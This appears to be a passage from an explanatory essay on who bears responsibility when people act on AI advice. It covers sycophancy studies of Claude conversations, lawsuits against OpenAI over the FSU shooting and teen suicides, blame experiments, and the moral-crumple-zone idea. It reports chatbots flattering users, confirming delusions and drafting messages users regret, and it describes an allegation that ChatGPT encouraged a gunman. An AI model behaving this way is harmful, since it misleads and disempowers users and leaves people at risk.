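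This result seems to conflict with the experiment in which an AI raised three times as much as professional fundraisers. The sums and charities were different, but the fundraising model was also told to get people to donate, while ChatGPT was told only to give advice about the decision. If the instructions explain the difference, a chatbot's influence depends heavily on instructions that the provider writes and the user usually never sees.

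An adviser who always agrees may also do harm by failing to talk someone out of a bad decision. If a woman is about to send her boss a furious email, a good friend will try to stop her. A chatbot that calls the email courageous didn't give her the idea, but if she consults it instead of the friend, nobody tries to stop her. The donation experiment couldn't detect this kind of harm because the human advisers were strangers and hardly ever challenged anyone either.

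### What happens in real conversations?

Experiments can't show how often such things happen in ordinary use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for them in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week of December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic. The paper calls people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

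Transcripts rarely show what a person really values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, such as a chatbot confirming a user's delusion or a user asking it to make all his decisions. They also looked for signs that disempowerment had occurred, such as a user expressing regret.

| What the conversation could distort | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
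| Beliefs about reality | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None found |
| Actions | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

The last column also includes conversations with only moderate potential. The rates are low, but the researchers calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe potential to distort beliefs. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

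These are rough estimates. To protect users' privacy, the researchers didn't read the conversations. One Claude model discarded irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a separate test, over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because "moderate" counts as agreeing with "severe". Severe cases are so rare that if the model wrongly rated just 1 ordinary conversation in 1,000 as severe, these mistakes would outnumber the severe cases in any single row of the table.

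The true rate of harm could also be higher than the rate in the table, because the first model missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations and a user who follows bad advice may never return to complain. The study also did not compare chatbots with human advisers, so it is unknown how often a friend or a fortune-teller would confirm the same suspicions.

The study is more informative about how the distortion happens. Most often, the chatbot agreed too readily with what users already believed, for example that their relatives were conspiring against them. It rarely invented facts. In other conversations it wrote complete messages to partners and family members, which users sent and sometimes immediately regretted. The researchers illustrate this regret with phrases such as "it wasn't me". Writing the message is much closer to making the decision than to supplying information for it,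 even though the user still has to send it.

Users rated conversations with a potential for disempowerment more positively than average. The ratings were lower only when there were signs, often including regret, that users had acted or judged against their own values. Companies use such ratings to train their models, so satisfied users could unintentionally teach a chatbot to flatter them. When the researchers tested one model that Anthropic uses to score answers during training, it neither strongly encouraged nor discouraged disempowering answers.

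A provider with this evidence can no longer say that it couldn't have known. It also can't use users' satisfaction to show that its chatbot serves them well, because people who have come to believe something false are often pleased with the conversation.

### Good reasons and manipulation

Changing someone's mind isn't wrong in itself. A chatbot that persuades a smoker to quit by telling him the true risks has influenced him, but he has little to complain about. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which AI talked people out of conspiracy theories and research in which it talked them into some. We can't tell which of these a chatbot is doing from how much it changes people's beliefs.

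One way researchers can distinguish persuasion by good reasons from manipulation is to change the quality of the reasons and keep everything else the same. An honest argument should lose its force when its premises are false or don't support its conclusion, while a manipulative one may work just as well.

*Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice if it came with a bad justification. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), an AI's recommendations about moral dilemmas influenced people about as much as human social pressure when the AI gave reasons, and less when it didn't. So people don't simply obey a chatbot, but in the political experiments, true and false claims were about equally associated with persuasion. People seem to notice when an argument is missing or obviously weak, but not when a confident statistic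 is wrong.

Experiments are much worse at detecting an unfair selection of facts than at detecting false claims. Researchers can check each of the 20 facts about the tram line, but they have no answer key for which facts a fair adviser would have included. Argyle's *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* describes an ideal of democratic debate in which people change their minds because of the better argument, which requires reliable information about many positions. A chatbot that argues for only one side doesn't provide that, even if everything it says is true. A barrister also argues for only one side, but in court the other side has a barrister too, and everyone knows whom each of them represents.

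Sycophancy is easier to test for. Researchers could give a chatbot a brother's account of a quarrel with his sister in one conversation and her account in another, with the same facts in both. If it tells each sibling that they behaved reasonably and the other was at fault, its verdict depends on who is asking, and neither should treat it as information about the quarrel.

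## ChatGPT in court: the defence that it gave public facts

A chatbot that tells both sides of a quarrel they were right gives bad information. In the lawsuits over the Florida State University shooting, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT gave good information and that the company isn't to blame for what a user may have done with it.

### The lawsuits so far

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six on the university's campus in Tallahassee. Vandana Joshi, whose husband was killed, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026. She alleges that the accused student asked ChatGPT about weapons, the campus and news coverage of earlier attacks, and that OpenAI should have built ChatGPT to recognise the threat and alert a human. He has pleaded not guilty, according to Martin. Cross (2026) reports in *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* that a survivor also sued OpenAI in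 August.

OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss Joshi's suit. It argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Joshi has replied that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

On 1 June Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI over ChatGPT. NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses* reports that the state accuses the company and its chief executive of aiding mass shooters, among many other things, and is conducting a separate criminal investigation. A federal judge sent the lawsuit back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Florida then asked for a temporary injunction that would keep minors off ChatGPT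 and stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). No court has tested the state's allegations at trial.

OpenAI's public reply was that ChatGPT gave factual answers that anyone could find in public sources, and that "it did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity". Together with its statement that ChatGPT is not responsible for the crime, this amounts to four claims:

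1. The answers were true.
2. The facts were available elsewhere.
3. ChatGPT did not encourage the crime.
4. The crime was the criminal's own choice.

### Were the answers true?

Joshi's complaint is that ChatGPT answered at all, not that it made a mistake, so accuracy is not a good defence. It would be one in cases like the English ones, where the valuers and doctors had to pay only for the consequences of their information being wrong. But if a hotel receptionist tells an angry man which room his former wife is staying in, the receptionist's answer is dangerous because it is accurate.

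"Factual" answers can also include generalisations about what tends to happen. *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (Brown, 2026) describes ChatGPT's account of which shootings attract publicity as neutral information, and objects to a journalist's statement that ChatGPT had "advised" the gunman. That account is a generalisation, which is closer to a prediction than to a share price on the British regulator's scale. Whether it is advice depends on what the user has revealed about his purpose. A media student could ask the same question for an essay, and Brown thinks nothing in the gunman's questions obviously pointed to murder.

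### Could he have found the facts elsewhere?

A driver looking for a ferry stops at a crossroads. Two people there both tell him to turn left, although the harbour is on the right, and he misses the ferry. If either had kept quiet, he would have followed the other's directions. So neither is a but-for cause of his missing the ferry, although nobody else misled him. Philosophers call this overdetermination, which means that an outcome has two or more causes, each sufficient on its own.

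Now suppose the second person is standing at the next corner, ready to give the same wrong direction, but the driver has already turned left and never gets there. The websites a ChatGPT user could have visited are like this second person. The table shows where the but-for test fails.

| Who misdirected the driver | Is the first person a but-for cause? | Did the first person contribute? |
|---|---|---|
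| Only the first person | Yes | Yes |
| Both | No | Yes |
| The first, but the second would have done so at the next corner | No | Yes |
| Only the second | No | No |

The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a better test, under which something is a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of actual conditions that were together enough to produce the outcome. The first person's direction, the driver's trust in it and his lack of a map were together enough to make him miss the ferry, and the other two would not have been enough without the direction. The person at the next corner never spoke, so she isn't part of any such set. American courts often ask the vaguer question of whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) uses this phrase about OpenAI.

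The information's availability elsewhere therefore weakens the claim that the shooting would not have happened without ChatGPT. Brown calls it "silly" to imagine that the gunman needed a chatbot, and may well be right. But ChatGPT may still have contributed by telling him things he could have read elsewhere. To show that it contributed nothing, OpenAI would need evidence that he already knew the answers or didn't use them. Even the weaker claim, that the shooting would have happened without ChatGPT, requires evidence that he *would* have looked elsewhere and found what he wanted, not just that he could have.

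Whether a fact is public matters more when a legislature or a company is deciding what chatbots should refuse to answer. If anyone can find a dangerous fact with one search, a chatbot's refusal to state it probably won't prevent many crimes.

### What a conversation adds to scattered facts

Someone who wants to walk to a tidal island needs to know the tide times, the bus times, the route, the weather and how long the crossing takes. All five are public. If she has a 90% chance of finding and understanding each one on her own, and the chances are independent, her chance of getting all five right is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. A good assistant collects them, leaves out what doesn't matter, allows for her slow dog and corrects her when she misreads the tide table. Each public source contains some of the facts, but none does all of this. A very determined walker would have a better than 90% chance with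 each fact, so the assistant would mainly save her an afternoon of research.

ChatGPT can further tailor its answers using what it has stored about a person. The Florida Attorney General describes a memory feature, introduced in 2024 and switched on by default, that draws on past conversations. This can make a public fact more useful to users, including those planning a crime.

Dialogue also gives the provider more chance to notice danger than an atlas gives its publisher, who never learns who opened it or why. According to Orlando Weekly, journalists at the Florida Phoenix reviewed 13,000 messages between the accused man and ChatGPT from the 13 months before the shooting. Much of this material was ordinary. Brown notes that Joshi's own complaint mentions homework, exercise and dating advice, and that nobody has established whether ChatGPT could draw on the accused man's earlier worrying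 conversations when it answered his later questions, though it should be possible to find out from OpenAI's records.

### Did ChatGPT encourage him?

Joshi alleges that the conversations "emboldened and encouraged" him. According to Brown, she also acknowledges that ChatGPT advised him to see a therapist and twice directed him to a suicide prevention line. Both could be true across 13,000 messages. In the experiments on sycophancy, chatbots rarely told people directly that they were right, but still left them more convinced of it. A court would therefore have to examine how ChatGPT responded to his grievances over time, as well as whether it ever expressed approval of violence.

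The answer affects the defence that he made his own choice, because a provider who supplies the motive usually can't rely on it. It also affects the criminal investigation. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, said that a human who had written ChatGPT's replies would face charges as an accessory to murder, according to Deseret News' *Is ChatGPT complicit in murder?*. His comparison leaves out what the human knew, which matters because criminal complicity generally requires someone to know about the crime and mean to help, much as the US Supreme Court required conscious participation in *Taamneh*. A pen friend who answered the same questions without guessing their purpose would not be an accessory.

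Uthmeier's comparison is stronger as an accusation of carelessness. If an attentive person would have noticed the danger, perhaps OpenAI should have built a system that could detect it. Joshi's claims of negligence and defective design don't require her to prove that ChatGPT encouraged anyone.

### The criminal's own choice

This is OpenAI's best argument. Whoever committed the murders did so deliberately, and nobody suggests the company wanted them. New York's highest court relied on similar reasoning in November 2026, when it ruled for Meta, Google and Reddit over the Buffalo shooting. That decision doesn't bind Florida courts.

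However, American courts accept that a later crime need not break the causal chain if the risk of such a crime is what made the earlier conduct careless. For example, if a hotel clerk gives a guest's room key to a stranger who then steals her jewellery, the hotel can't defend itself by saying that the thief acted freely, because thieves are the reason hotels are careful with keys.

The dispute is then about whether OpenAI had a duty to guard against violent users and could foresee what this one would do. OpenAI denies both. Joshi could point to therapists, who in some US states must act when a patient threatens someone. In the best-known case, *Tarasoff* (1976), California's Supreme Court based this duty on the therapist's special relationship with the patient. It would be a large step to extend that duty to a company with hundreds of millions of users, most of whom have never spoken to an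 employee.

But OpenAI also says that it works continuously to "detect harmful intent". That makes it harder to argue that nobody could have expected a user to be dangerous, even though it isn't a promise to catch every dangerous user.

### Who answers when a chatbot answers?

Air Canada used a different defence in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). A man whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot wrongly told him that he could apply after buying his ticket, and Air Canada refused him a refund. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told him. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity "responsible for its own actions", and called this a remarkable submission.

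The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees, because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for everything on it. The chatbot had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another. This reasoning is hard to fault. Even if an AI could deserve blame, a chatbot has no money to refund a fare. The decision doesn't bind other courts.

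Character Technologies took almost the opposite position, arguing that the First Amendment protects the public's right to receive what its chatbots write. Megan Garcia had sued the company in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had talked to its chatbots for months, died by suicide. In written testimony to the US Senate, Garcia (2025) complained of a memory that captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids".

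In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to rule at that early stage that the app's output was speech. She also allowed Garcia to treat the app as a product, but only for claims about defects in its design, not about the ideas it expressed. This roughly follows the distinction earlier courts drew between aeronautical charts and a mushroom encyclopedia. FIRE, a free speech organisation, supported taking the speech question to a higher court in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025). The company settled with Garcia and other families in January 2026, so the courts will not resolve these questions in this case.

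Joshi's suit shows why the line between design and content is hard to draw. She presents her claim as one about design, and an alarm that notifies a human does sound like a design feature. But an alarm is needed only because of what some conversations contain, so her claim depends on what the user and ChatGPT wrote to each other.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide allege that ChatGPT helped and encouraged him. OpenAI replied in November 2025 that his misuse of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm. It pointed to its terms of use, which forbid minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's permission and forbid anyone from using it for self-harm. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

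Misuse is a reasonable defence when a manufacturer couldn't have expected it. A chair maker who knows that people stand on chairs can't escape responsibility by printing "for sitting only" underneath. Likewise, OpenAI could have expected distressed teenagers to talk to a chatbot that millions of teenagers use. The repeated referrals are better evidence for OpenAI than the terms are, because they show what the product did. How much they help depends on what else ChatGPT wrote to him.

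### Suing over the advertising instead

On 14 October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI, each in its own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims to the public about ChatGPT's safety and presenting it as "trustworthy and reliable".

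A consumer protection claim avoids much of the argument about intervening choices. Under Florida's law, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to their detriment. A state has to prove that the company misled people, but not that ChatGPT caused a particular death. Florida can ask for up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the eight states want damages, penalties and court orders changing how ChatGPT works. OpenAI replied that it already has parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users.

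The states still have to show that particular statements were misleading. Florida's complaint opens with a screenshot of OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT was "built with safety in mind", to which Florida responds, "Not so." But that claim describes an intention, and it could be true even if the product is unsafe. A specific promise, such as one that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers, would be easier to test.

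### What disclaimers can and cannot do

A disclaimer can determine who bears a risk when both sides understand it and either could walk away. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), an advertising agency asked a bank whether one of the agency's clients was creditworthy. The bank gave a favourable answer "without responsibility", and the client later failed. The House of Lords held that those words protected the bank. In *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1989), however, the Lords refused to let a surveyor rely on a disclaimer against the buyer of a modest house, because buyers like her usually relied on such surveys and had little power to negotiate.

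ChatGPT's users are more like the house buyer. The Florida Attorney General complains that they can't negotiate the terms, and that they can start using ChatGPT without an account, before being shown any terms. The state also alleges that advertisements promoting ChatGPT for tasks such as managing one's health don't mention that it can be wrong. If so, the company is asking people to rely on ChatGPT's answers in its advertisements while telling them not to in its terms.

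A specific, well-timed warning can help. In the search engine experiments, detailed warnings reduced the influence of biased rankings by more than half, though they didn't remove it. A general notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes gives users much less information, because it is the same whether the dose ChatGPT gives is correct or wrong.

Disclaimers help least in a case like Joshi's. The people shot on the campus were not parties to any agreement between the gunman and OpenAI, so its terms can't have made them accept the risk. And a warning about mistakes doesn't address a complaint about correct answers.

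### The cost of refusing

OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is "a general-purpose tool" is a serious one. Hunters ask how guns work, and novelists and frightened students ask about school shootings. If chatbots refused to discuss these subjects, many people would lose useful answers, and a determined criminal would look elsewhere. Brown adds that companies afraid of lawsuits would report innocent users to the police, who would waste time on them and might harm some. Users might also move to foreign chatbots whose makers ignore American police.

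A simple calculation supports this worry. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot in a year and 10 of them are planning an attack. Suppose also that a very good detector identifies 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags only 1 in 10,000 of the others.

| | Number of people | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Planning an attack | 10 | 9 |
| Everyone else | About 100 million | About 10,000 |

Fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the flagged users would be dangerous. Sending all their names to the police would be a bad policy, even with a detector far better than anyone is likely to have.

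Refusing a question is much less drastic than reporting someone, though, and the claim that the facts are available elsewhere also works against OpenAI. If the gunman could easily have found the answers with a search engine, so can the novelist, and a refusal delays her by only a few minutes. OpenAI can reply that a curious person gives up sooner than a determined criminal, so refusals mostly stop the wrong people. That is probably true of a ban on whole subjects, but it is less true of a system that answers general questions about guns and becomes more careful when the user has also talked about wanting to hurt people.

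OpenAI could also have its own staff read flagged conversations before anyone called the police. At 50 conversations a day, one reviewer would need about 200 working days to read the 10,000 in the example. The expense would be trivial for a company valued at $852 billion, but a stranger would read the private conversations of nearly 10,000 people who had done nothing wrong.

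## Whom people blame when an AI only gave advice

After the Florida shooting, OpenAI said that ChatGPT wasn't responsible for the crime. Researchers have asked members of the public similar questions about who is responsible when people act on advice from other AI systems. The answers help show whether calling a system informational hides responsibility that exists. People tend to hold the AI adviser responsible as well as the person who acted, but they often overlook the company that built the system.

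### A warning at the junction

In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) asked 746 people to read a short story about a driver at a junction in bad visibility. Another car was approaching from the right and had priority. The driver had an AI assistant that could only advise him, either by voice or by making the steering wheel vibrate. The versions of the story differed in whether the assistant was on and whether the cars crashed. Participants rated the driver's and the assistant's responsibility on a scale from −100 to 100.

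| | Crash | No crash |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's rating, assistant on instead of off | 28 points lower | 43 points lower |
| Assistant's rating, on instead of off | 47 points higher | 137 points higher |
| Driver compared with active assistant | Driver 68 points higher | No clear difference |

People held the assistant partly responsible even though it only informed the driver and they described it as a tool when asked. Whether it spoke or vibrated made no difference. People gave the assistant far more credit than blame. Its rating was 86 points higher when the cars didn't crash, while the driver's rating was about the same either way.

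In a follow-up, 194 people read the crash story with an ordinary warning device instead of an AI. The device's rating didn't rise when it was on, so Longin and colleagues conclude that people see responsibility as shared with an AI but not with a simpler tool. The evidence that only an AI excuses the driver is weaker, because his rating still fell by 17 points with the ordinary device, though in this smaller group their main analysis couldn't rule out chance.

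### Does advice work as an excuse?

Albright suggested that Kentucky judges set lenient bail more readily when they could point to a lenient recommendation. That caution would be sensible if the public accepts such a recommendation as an excuse. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) tested whether people accept advice as an excuse when real money is at stake.

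Decision-makers chose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a carbon-offsetting charity. Some first read advice from a person or GPT-4 recommending one of the options. Then 633 Americans could spend up to 20 of their own points punishing each choice, and every point they spent took three from the decision-maker. They spent an average of 5.41 points punishing a selfish choice that nobody had advised.

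| Advice before the selfish choice | From a person | From GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Be selfish | 4.35 points | 4.33 points |
| Be generous | 6.21 points | 6.03 points |

Following selfish advice reduced the punishment by about a fifth, and ignoring generous advice increased it by about an eighth. Whether the advice came from a person or an AI made no detectable difference. If professionals can expect similar treatment, they have a reason to follow software's advice even when they are free to ignore it, because they will be punished less for a mistake if they followed the advice. But these decision-makers were deliberately selfish, and people may judge an honest mistake differently.

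Leib and colleagues also summarise a 2024 experiment in which advice encouraging dishonesty led people to lie more for money. People followed such advice about as readily from an AI as from a human, and felt they shared responsibility with the adviser to the same degree in both cases. So bad advice can make people behave worse and give them an excuse afterwards.

### Blaming the AI is not blaming its maker

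*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) compared AI and human advisers in bail hearings. It reports two experiments, each with about 200 Americans, based on the cases of real Florida defendants whom COMPAS had scored. In the first experiment, an AI or a human judge advised the deciding judge, who always followed the advice. In the second, the AI or a human judge made the decision.

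Participants rated eight kinds of responsibility. They thought humans had more authority, skill and duty to do the job well than AI systems did. Yet they assigned similar causal responsibility, blame and liability to both, whether the AI advised or decided, and they gave neither much blame. Most of all, they wanted advisers and decision-makers, human or AI, to justify themselves.

These results don't entirely agree with the punishment experiment, in which people assigned slightly more responsibility to a human adviser than to an AI. When a decision-maker had followed selfish advice, people rated responsibility at 37.8 if the adviser was human and 35.7 if it was an AI, on a scale where 0 meant the decision-maker was fully responsible and 100 meant the adviser was. This difference didn't affect how much they punished. Leib and colleagues also cite research in which people blamed machines less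 than humans for similar mistakes.

The results probably differ partly because the experiments asked different kinds of questions. Participants in the punishment experiment had to divide a fixed amount of responsibility, so the adviser could gain some only if the decision-maker lost it. Participants in the bail experiments rated only the adviser or decision-maker named in the question. They could blame an AI adviser heavily without excusing the judge, so their answers don't show whether the AI's advice protected the judge from blame.

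None of these experiments measured how much people blamed the company that built the AI. Someone who blames the AI may mean the company, or may have forgotten that a company built it. Lima and colleagues warn that companies could exploit this through "agency laundering", distancing themselves from a suspect action by blaming the algorithm. They cite Facebook, which blamed its algorithm for creating antisemitic categories that advertisers could target.

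*Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes a subtler way that people can overlook the maker's role. If a company truthfully promises that its software is right 95% of the time, customers may come to see the 5% error rate as an inherent property of the software, even though someone decided that 95% was good enough to sell.

### How much does the person still decide?

Ratings tell us what people believe about responsibility. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to calculate one part of it, the human's causal responsibility. Their main example is a weapon that identifies targets automatically but leaves the final decision to an operator. For a system that sorts things into two categories, the formula is:

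responsibility = H(X|Y) ÷ H(X) = (H(X,Y) − H(Y)) ÷ H(X)

Here X is the person's choice, Y is the system's classification, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, calculated as H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has 0. H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about the person's choice that remains once we know the classification, so the formula gives the share of the choice that the system's output doesn't determine.

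Imagine a customs officer who decides which parcels to open. Her software is better than she is at spotting smuggled goods. It recommends opening half of the parcels, and she follows it 98 times out of 100. Once in every 100 parcels she opens one that it would have let through, and once she lets through one that it would have opened. The calculation goes like this:

- The software's two answers are equally common, so H(Y) = 1 bit.
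- She also opens half of the parcels, so H(X) = 1 bit.
- The four combinations of answer and choice have probabilities of 0.49, 0.49, 0.01 and 0.01, so H(X,Y) ≈ 1.14 bits.
- Her responsibility is (1.14 − 1) ÷ 1, or about 14%.

She makes the final decision on every parcel, but her causal responsibility is only 14%. If she followed the software 90% of the time, with her disagreements again evenly split, it would be 47%.

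The measure has some odd consequences. An officer who decided each parcel by coin toss would score 100%, because the software's output wouldn't predict her choices. One who always did the opposite of what the software recommended would score 0%, because its output would predict her choices perfectly. So would an expert who reached the same conclusions as the software without looking at it. The measure of influence applied earlier to risk scores handles the expert better, because reversing the software's output wouldn't change her decisions. But estimating that influence requires an experiment, whereas this formula needs only a record of the software's recommendations and the officer's decisions.

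Douer and Meyer acknowledge other limits. Their model assumes that the person knows how good the system is and that neither of them changes over time. It describes an average over many decisions, so it can't show who caused a particular mistake. It also leaves out how much is at stake, so missing a bomb counts the same as missing a box of cigars. Causal responsibility is also only one kind of responsibility. The officer may have a duty to check parcels, or deserve blame for not checking them, whatever her percentage. The software's maker isn't automatically responsible for the other 86% either, since her employer may have chosen the software and given her ten seconds per parcel.

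In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), Douer and Meyer compared the model with what people did. Sixty students used the length of a rectangle to judge whether a factory item was defective, while a red or green light showed a system's verdict. The researchers made the task easier for some students than for others, and each student worked with both a weaker and a stronger system.

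| Student's own ability | System | Responsibility predicted | Responsibility measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Low | Strong | 12% | 46% |
| High | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| High | Strong | 47% | 60% |

The prediction assumes that people make the best possible use of the system. It was badly wrong for weak students with a strong system, who relied too much on their own judgement and would have scored better by just obeying the light. Their causal responsibility was higher than predicted because they made worse decisions. A company or regulator that tried to maximise people's causal responsibility could therefore make outcomes worse.

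### The nearest human takes the blame

The customs officer shows that someone can have full authority over a decision but little effect on it. If a bomb gets through, the public will probably still ask why she didn't open the parcel. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this situation after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when a complex system fails, even though she had only limited control over it. Blaming her protects the technology's reputation.

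Two of Elish's examples are accidents in which operators had misleading information. During the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the control room had no direct display of the cooling water level in the steam generator. The operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full, so they concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps. News coverage in the following weeks focused on human error.

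In 2009 Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. After ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, one pilot raised the nose until the plane stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The angle became so steep that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned. American news reports still focused on the pilots' failure to understand what was happening.

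Elish accepts that the operators and pilots made serious mistakes, but objects that the coverage neglected the designers, managers and regulators who had shaped the conditions for those mistakes. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) offers two explanations for this. The nearest person's failure to step in is the cause that observers notice most easily, and that person is often the easiest to sue.

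Prosecutors can make the same choice. A self-driving Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona in 2018 after its software failed to recognise her correctly. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) notes that the safety driver faced a charge of negligent homicide. According to Elish, the manufacturer had fitted the car with automatic braking, but it was off whenever Uber's software was driving.

People sometimes blame the machine instead of its operator. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it hadn't delivered the dose, so they delivered it again. The press blamed the computer. Elish suggests that this was partly because the technicians couldn't have known about the fault. The accidents also became public only after months of inquiries, when investigators had already traced the problem to the manufacturer.

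Elish describes how the American public perceives blame, not legal liability, and a few famous accidents can't show how common the pattern is. The driving experiment supports a milder version of it. People held the driver less responsible when an assistant was involved, whereas a driver who was a perfect crumple zone would have taken all the blame. But they rated the driver much more responsible than the assistant for a crash, and rated the two about equally responsible for avoiding one.

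This is a danger for anyone who signs off on an AI's advice. Doctors, for example, often accept wrong suggestions from software even when they could check them. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which is about rescue workers who supervise groups of drones, suggests logging what an operator could see when she approved a decision, not just that she approved it. An investigator could then tell whether she ignored a warning or never received one.

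### Whose values are in the score?

Responsibility can also be missing when nothing has gone wrong and nobody is looking for someone to blame. In *Owning Decisions*, Zeiser (2024) imagines a recruiter, Susan, who uses AI to rank job applicants. When Susan chooses by herself, her decision expresses what she values in a colleague. If she follows a ranking without understanding which qualities raise an applicant's rank, her decision is partly based on values she has never endorsed. Zeiser calls this an attributability gap. It differs from an accountability gap because everyone may agree that Susan should answer for a bad choice, even though the choice doesn't reflect her values.

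The problem is obvious when software recommends a candidate. Zeiser argues that it can also arise with purely descriptive output, because developers have to decide what to measure, which data to use and which errors matter most. We can test this claim on a program that estimates the chance that a mole is cancerous and labels it "suspicious" above some cut-off. If those are the only two harms that matter, the best cut-off is:

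cut-off = harm of a needless removal ÷ (harm of a needless removal + harm of a missed cancer)

Using a cut-off of 10% means treating a missed cancer as 9 times as bad as a needless removal, while using 2% means treating it as 49 times as bad. A mole with a 5% chance of being cancerous is suspicious under the 2% cut-off but not under the 10% one. A doctor who sees only the label "suspicious" is also accepting someone's view of how much needless surgery is worth risking to catch one more cancer, even though the label sounds like a fact about the mole.

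In the bail experiments, for example, the researchers turned COMPAS scores into advice by labelling scores from 1 to 5 "grant bail" and scores from 6 to 10 "deny bail". COMPAS rates 6 and 7 as medium risk. If the researchers had used "deny bail" only for high-risk scores, the advice for defendants with a 6 or 7 would have been "grant bail".

A company can largely solve the cut-off problem by showing the doctor the percentage and letting her choose. The problem is harder when the value choice is in the target variable, which is whatever the software learns to predict. Zeiser's Susan likes a good work ethic but is wary of workaholics. Suppose her software is advertised as identifying "good employees", but its developers measured this by hours of overtime. It will give high scores to workaholics. Showing her the percentages won't help, because even a perfectly accurate prediction of overtime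 doesn't measure the work ethic she wants.

Zeiser is right that descriptive output can carry values that aren't the user's, but they can still be someone else's. Somebody chose overtime as the measure, perhaps only because the payroll records were easy to get. Zeiser mentions face-analysis programs that misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women most often, and attributes this to careless use of unrepresentative data rather than to a deliberate judgement. Developers can be held responsible for carelessness as well as for deliberate choices.

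Zeiser also concedes that everyone depends on other people's values. A doctor who reads a drug trial, for example, relies on the researchers' view of what counts as an improvement. He thinks machine learning can be worse because many of the choices rest on intuitions that developers may never write down. He proposes letting users either see and endorse the values in a system or adjust them. Software that only highlights which facts affected a score isn't enough, since users also need to know why those facts should count.

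### Does using a tool mean adopting its values?

One reply is that Susan makes the software's values her own by deciding to use it. Nobody forces her to, and she could ask what the scores mean. Babushkina supports part of this reply in *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*. She argues that people who rely on an AI remain free, unlike someone with a gun to their head. They can look for relevant information and have a duty to evaluate the reasons the AI gives them. Unless somebody deceives or forces them, they may deserve blame for letting their judgement deteriorate.

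This is a good argument for holding Susan accountable, but it doesn't make the values hers. Someone who signs a contract without reading it has to keep to its terms, but nobody would infer her opinions from them. Zeiser adds that if the software happens to reward what Susan values without her knowing, the ranking still doesn't express her judgement.

The reply also depends on whether the user could have found out that the advice was unreliable. In one of Babushkina's examples, you are deciding whether to adopt an animal you can't see, and an AI tells you how likely it is to be a dog. The AI has an excellent record, but it recognises wolves by the snow in the background of their photographs. You are free to reject its answer, but you have no reason to. Its developers could have discovered the problem by testing it on a photograph of a wolf in a green field.

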